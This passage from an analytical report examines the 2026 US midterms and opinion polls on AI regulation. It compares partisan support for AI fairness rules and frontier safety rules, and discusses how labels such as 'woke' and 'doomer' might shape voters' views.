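| South Carolina Senate, Andrews's own campaign | Democratic | Graham is "Data Center Darline" | None | Andrews won |

The Democratic wave explains most of this pattern better than any message about AI does. Democrats won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). If AI safety appeals had decided the races, the Republicans Public First backed should have done about as well as the Democrats it backed.

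The law firm WilmerHale called AI a newly prominent issue but thought many factors had driven the results. Candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, utility bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. These issues fall outside fairness rules and do not include catastrophic risk. Hashim judged that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

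The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, which offers some support for this explanation. But the question combined the two subjects, and a lifelong Democrat could call data centers a major factor without having considered voting for anyone else.

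The local ballot measures on data centers are clearer evidence because they did not involve a candidate or a party. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41, but the measures were about construction projects, not AI fairness rules or frontier AI safety rules.

### Reading a label into a result

A super PAC's overall win rate can mislead because the PAC chooses its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which boasted of winning about 92% of its races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. The 74 wins are weak evidence that the ads' message worked, since those candidates were likely to win whatever the ads said.

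A different problem in competitive races is that too many factors vary at once. Bores faced $8 million in attacks, had perhaps twice that in support, and ran against a candidate with Nadler's endorsement and Bloomberg's money. If the phrase "bought and sold" lost him five points and the extra publicity gained him five, the result would look the same as if neither had mattered. To measure the phrase's effect, a researcher would have to show it to some voters and withhold it from similar voters, but in Manhattan both sides were advertising to the same people.

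Politicians still react to election results. According to Gizmodo, Bores wrote before the primary that Democratic leaders were telling candidates in competitive seats to avoid talking about AI. Leicht likewise thought the spending was scaring politicians away from the subject. If politicians were cautious, it did not last. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026).

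Hashim expects members of Congress to fear Leading the Future less after its losses. He predicts that early in 2027 they will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. The forecast may be optimistic. He wrote it the morning after the election, for a publication whose main funder also supports AI safety groups. Overcoming a filibuster takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republican senators if they held 56 seats, or five if they held the 55 in WilmerHale's count, and Trump would still have to sign the bill. Hashim also thinks Congress may consider strict liability for developers and a halt to data center construction, but he does not mention a fairness rule.

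## What the public thinks of each kind of rule

Opinion polls are a better test than the midterm results of whether voters have followed the partisan labels, because pollsters can ask about AI alone, while votes also reflected everything else on the ballot. Most Republican voters say they support government action on both fairness and frontier safety, although pollsters seldom ask about the two separately. This suggests that most have not taken up the complaints of Trump and Sacks.

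### "AI regulation" in general

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted between February 17 and March 20, 2026. Of those surveyed, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI and 8% said "too much". By party, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said "too little". The margin of error was 3.5 points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so the true Republican figure could be slightly below half.

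The wording of Annenberg's question probably made the parties look further apart than they are. Respondents had to judge what the government had done, when Trump had been running it for a year. A Republican who wants AI rules may not want to criticize a Republican administration. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked whether people wanted more regulation or less. Its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more in October, a gap of 13 points compared with Annenberg's 24.

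Republicans' usual dislike of regulation seems weaker when the subject is AI. In November 2025, the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters to choose between two worries about government regulation (*National AI Toplines*, 2025). On AI, 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose the same worry. On business in general, 65% of Democrats chose one worry and 61% of Republicans chose the other.

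Local officials moved in the same direction earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became popular, support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republican local officials and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16. The officials were less united on particular policies. About 72% wanted regulation to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair", but only 52% wanted audits of hiring tools for bias. Officials who cared only about safety and those who cared only about fairness could both support the first policy, whereas the audits address only fairness.

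### Bias and catastrophe as separate questions

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation comes closest to asking the public about each kind of rule. It briefs respondents on a proposal and shows them arguments for and against it before asking for a decision. It surveyed 2,509 adults in February 2026 for *Common Ground 2026* (2026). In that survey, 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans supported requiring new AI programs to pass a government test before they could help decide who gets a job, a loan or insurance coverage. The same percentages supported an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI.

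If Republicans saw fairness rules as "woke" and frontier rules as merely cautious, they should have supported the test less than the treaty. But neither proposal is a pure example of its kind. The test would check for legal compliance, privacy and security as well as "unintended biases", so a Republican worried about hackers could support it for the security checks alone. The treaty would bind governments and might never lead to any duties for developers. The researchers also recruited participants from online panels that anyone can join, who may be unusually willing to read a long briefing.

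An earlier version of the survey, reported in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), included an argument close to the "woke AI" complaint. The researchers questioned 1,202 adults from July 30 to August 7, 2025, starting a week after Trump signed his order against "woke AI". The survey presented five arguments for testing decision-making AI and five against. The last argument against testing was that federal bureaucrats could insert their own bias into the tests and make AI programs put "certain values – liberal or conservative" above doing their job well. The researchers took this argument from a conservative group's post about a Democratic "plot to make AI woke" but left out the word "woke".

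Although 73% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats found the argument against the test convincing, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats then supported the test. Most Republicans accepted the substance of the complaint without rejecting the rule. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of the label, because the researchers had removed both that word and the accusation against one party. Everyone also read the same ten arguments, so the result doesn't show how many people changed their minds because of this one.

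The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that support for the test barely changed from 2024 to 2025. By February 2026, Republican support had fallen six points to 78%, still a large majority, while Democratic support had risen by one. Trump had attacked Colorado's fairness law by name between the 2025 and 2026 polls. The fall could be an early sign that some Republicans were following him, but samples of this size can easily differ by a few points by chance.

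The AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that favors regulating AI, asked the clearest poll question about frontier rules. In June 2026 it asked whether the government should set up a "formal review process" that the most advanced models must go through before wide release. According to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 68% of respondents were in favor, including 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans. A review before release goes beyond California's SB 53 and is closer to what Trump's allies requested in their May letter. The wording is fair but mentions no drawbacks, and respondents might have answered differently if they had just heard concerns about startups or China.

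### The 2024 study of safety and bias mitigation

In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024. They asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 7, how important accuracy, safety, bias mitigation and the promotion of "positive societal values" were when choosing an AI service. Safety meant measures to stop the AI from producing "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content". Bias mitigation meant efforts to reduce bias and ensure fairness across groups of people.

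| Feature | Average importance, United States | Average importance, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Safety | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Bias mitigation | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Positive societal values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Americans rated bias mitigation almost as highly as safety, but their ratings of bias mitigation varied more with ideology. Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. For each step toward the conservative end, the importance rating for bias mitigation fell by 0.11 points, after adjusting for party, sex, age and other traits. The most conservative Americans would therefore rate it about 0.7 points lower than the most liberal. For safety, the difference was about 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

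Conservatives may associate bias mitigation, but not safety, with progressive politics, which would explain this pattern. The American respondents also answered in the first week of March 2024, just after Google had stopped Gemini from generating images of people, so some conservatives may have had Gemini's images in mind. But the estimates are uncertain enough that ideology could matter about equally for both features. Sex mattered at least as much as ideology. American women rated bias mitigation 0.53 points higher than men did, and safety 0.69 points higher.

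Party explained little about the ratings beyond what ideology explained. With both countries combined, supporters of the Democratic Party and the German Greens rated all four features higher. Among Americans alone, leaning Democratic made no significant difference to the ratings of either safety or bias mitigation. Democrats and Republicans may still have given different answers, because the researchers had already accounted for ideology, and most liberals are Democrats.

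Jungherr and Rauchfleisch studied moderation, the adjustments a company makes to its model's outputs, rather than law. A libertarian, for example, might want an unbiased chatbot and still oppose a law that requires one. Job applicants do not choose the employer's hiring tool, so customers' preferences are a poor guide to the protection applicants would want. "Harmful content" also covers much more than a model helping to build a biological weapon. The study shows that conservatives viewed one goal less favorably than the other before Trump's orders, but it does not show how they would vote on Colorado's law or California's.

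### Polls after Trump's "conspiracy" post

Trump's attack on AI safety warnings in September 2026 was the clearest cue he had yet given Republicans on frontier risk. A two-day online poll of 1,007 likely voters began the day after he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy". *Trump and AI*, which reports the results, found that 73% of Republicans prioritized safety over innovation in AI and 18% chose innovation, compared with 80% and 10% of Democrats. The document names no sponsor, and a voter can favor "safety" without accepting any particular rule, but judging by these answers, Republicans do not appear to have adopted Trump's view.

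Many Republicans may not have known Trump's view, in which case it could not have influenced theirs. When asked whether he gave priority to innovation or safety, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% were not sure. While 77% approved of how he was doing his job, only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% had no opinion of it.

Trump's supporters had more time to hear from him before later polls. From September 24 to 28, the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel. In that survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too fast (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The parties gave similar importance to keeping AI under human control, which about eight in ten adults called extremely or very important (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think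 artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). They differed more on the environment and on competition with other countries.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Quinnipiac's summary gives no figures by party, but suppose Republicans are 30% of adults. Even if the remaining 14% of respondents were all Republicans, 16 of every 30 Republicans would have supported the standards.

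Support is weaker when the question mentions falling behind other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarized a Politico poll in mid-September in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind, and Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead over China. Someone can answer this way and still believe the danger is real, so "doomer" describes their objection poorly. Sacks's warning about China is probably a more effective argument against frontier rules than his accusations about their supporters.

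The size of the gap between the parties depends heavily on the question:

| Poll | Statement or proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb.–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Wants more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 |
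| Star-Telegram, June 2026 | Formal review of the most advanced models | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety has priority over innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | Tests for AI that makes important decisions | 82% | 78% | 4 |
| Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | Treaty on large-scale AI | 82% | 78% | 4 |

The two widest gaps come from questions about how things are going under Trump, and the two narrowest come from concrete proposals that respondents had time to study. Because the pollsters used different methods, the order of the gaps matters more than their exact sizes.

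### An experiment on the labels

None of these polls can show how the word "woke" or "doomer" affects voters, because no pollster randomly chose who would hear it. Experiments on AI policy have so far varied other things. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of invented policies. The researchers randomly varied what the policies contained, but not who had endorsed or insulted them. People chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than policies that put innovation first. Left-right ideology made no difference to that preference, but Americans were only about a seventh of the sample, so the average could hide a divide specific to the United States.

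Political scientists have run that kind of experiment on other subjects. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes one that Mullinix published in 2016. Participants rated either tax cuts or an education bill from 0 to 10 after reading different combinations of party endorsements, descriptions of how divided the parties were, and reasons why the issue mattered to them personally. All three influenced their opinions. The effect may not be the same size for AI, since the parties have argued about taxes for generations.

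A similar design would work for AI labels. Each participant would read about either a fairness rule that makes employers test hiring tools or a frontier safety rule that makes the largest developers test for catastrophic risks. Some would read no criticism. Others would read that the rule costs too much, that it is "woke", that "doomers" are behind it, or that it is regulatory capture. The complaint about cost is essential because almost any criticism will lower support, so the effect of "woke" is the drop beyond what the cost complaint causes. Researchers would attribute the criticism to Trump in half the cases, to separate the effect of the word from the effect of the speaker.

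The researchers would then ask every participant about the other kind of rule to find out whether the labels have merged. If Republicans who had read that a hiring rule was "woke" also became less supportive of testing frontier models, the label would have spread to safety rules. If only their support for the hiring rule fell, voters would still see the two kinds of rule as separate.

The study would need far more Republicans than an ordinary national poll, which has only several hundred. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in Republican support from 70% to 60%, it would need about 350 Republicans in each group, or 3,500 for the ten combinations of rule and criticism. Detecting a drop from 70% to 65% would take about 1,400 in each group.

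### Why legislators can ignore these majorities

Most Republicans tell pollsters they want more regulation of AI, yet Republican legislators often vote against it. The 2021 survey of state legislators found a similar gap between Republicans' concern about AI and their support for formal regulation. Four explanations are plausible, and all four probably contribute.

Few people base their votes on AI. Balara (2026) reported in May, in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, that 77% of voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent when a Fox News poll asked about it without comparing it to other issues. But when Navigator Research asked people to choose the five most important issues for the president and Congress, 21% included AI and 61% included inflation. AI's share had tripled since December 2025, so legislators may soon have more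 reason to care about the issue.

A minority of voters can influence a legislator more than the majority does if more of them would change their vote over the issue. Suppose that 64 of 100 Republican primary voters favor a frontier safety rule and 36 oppose it, but only 3 of the supporters and 7 of the opponents would change their vote over it. A legislator would then lose four more votes by supporting the rule than by opposing it. Campaign donors can add to the minority's influence.

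Broad poll questions can also miss disagreements that legislators have to settle when they write a bill. A respondent can support tests for "unintended biases" without deciding whether an unequal result counts as bias if nobody intended it. Colorado's legislators had to decide, and critics attacked the law most over disparate impact. Similarly, a voter's support for a "formal review" of advanced models doesn't show whether they think a federal agency should be able to block a release. Only 33% of Navigator Research's respondents put a new federal AI agency among the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, while 48% chose independent experts.

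Many of these opinions are also weakly held. In the 2025 Maryland survey, 77% of Republicans found convincing the argument that AI treats some groups worse and must be steered in the right direction, and 73% found convincing the argument that officials would insert their own bias. At least half of Republicans therefore found both convincing. Someone who did could support a fairness rule in a survey and later agree with a senator who voted against it.

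That gives party leaders room to shape public opinion. According to the theory of elite cues, which the political scientist John Zaller developed in the 1990s, most people take their positions from politicians they trust instead of working through each issue. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025) summarizes later research by Gilens and Murakawa, who found that cues work best when an issue is complex or people know little about it. AI policy fits this description. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians. Their beliefs about AI's economic effects already tended to follow party lines, and politicians could exploit that division. However, the survey covered jobs and prices, not discrimination or catastrophe.

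Some evidence suggests that voters do use party as a guide. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found that by February 2026, Democrats had gone from less to more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. The most likely reason is that Trump was now in charge of the government. In the Annenberg survey, the partisan gap was 24 points on whether the government had done too little, but 65 points on whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. Even so, the 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight policy areas that researchers asked about.

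Neither party yet has a consistent advantage with voters on AI. Republicans had a small lead on the issue in a September 2026 New York Times/Siena poll, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). Two weeks later, Democrats led by 42% to 29% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). When the Associated Press poll offered "neither" as an answer, 39% chose it, and the parties were almost tied at 23% and 21%. With loyalties this unsettled, voters could still follow a determined leader from either party.

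But leaders do not need to persuade voters if they can persuade legislators directly. Utah's frontier safety bill failed within a month of the White House's one-line letter. Nothing suggests that Utah's Republican voters changed their minds in that time, and most had probably never heard of the bill.
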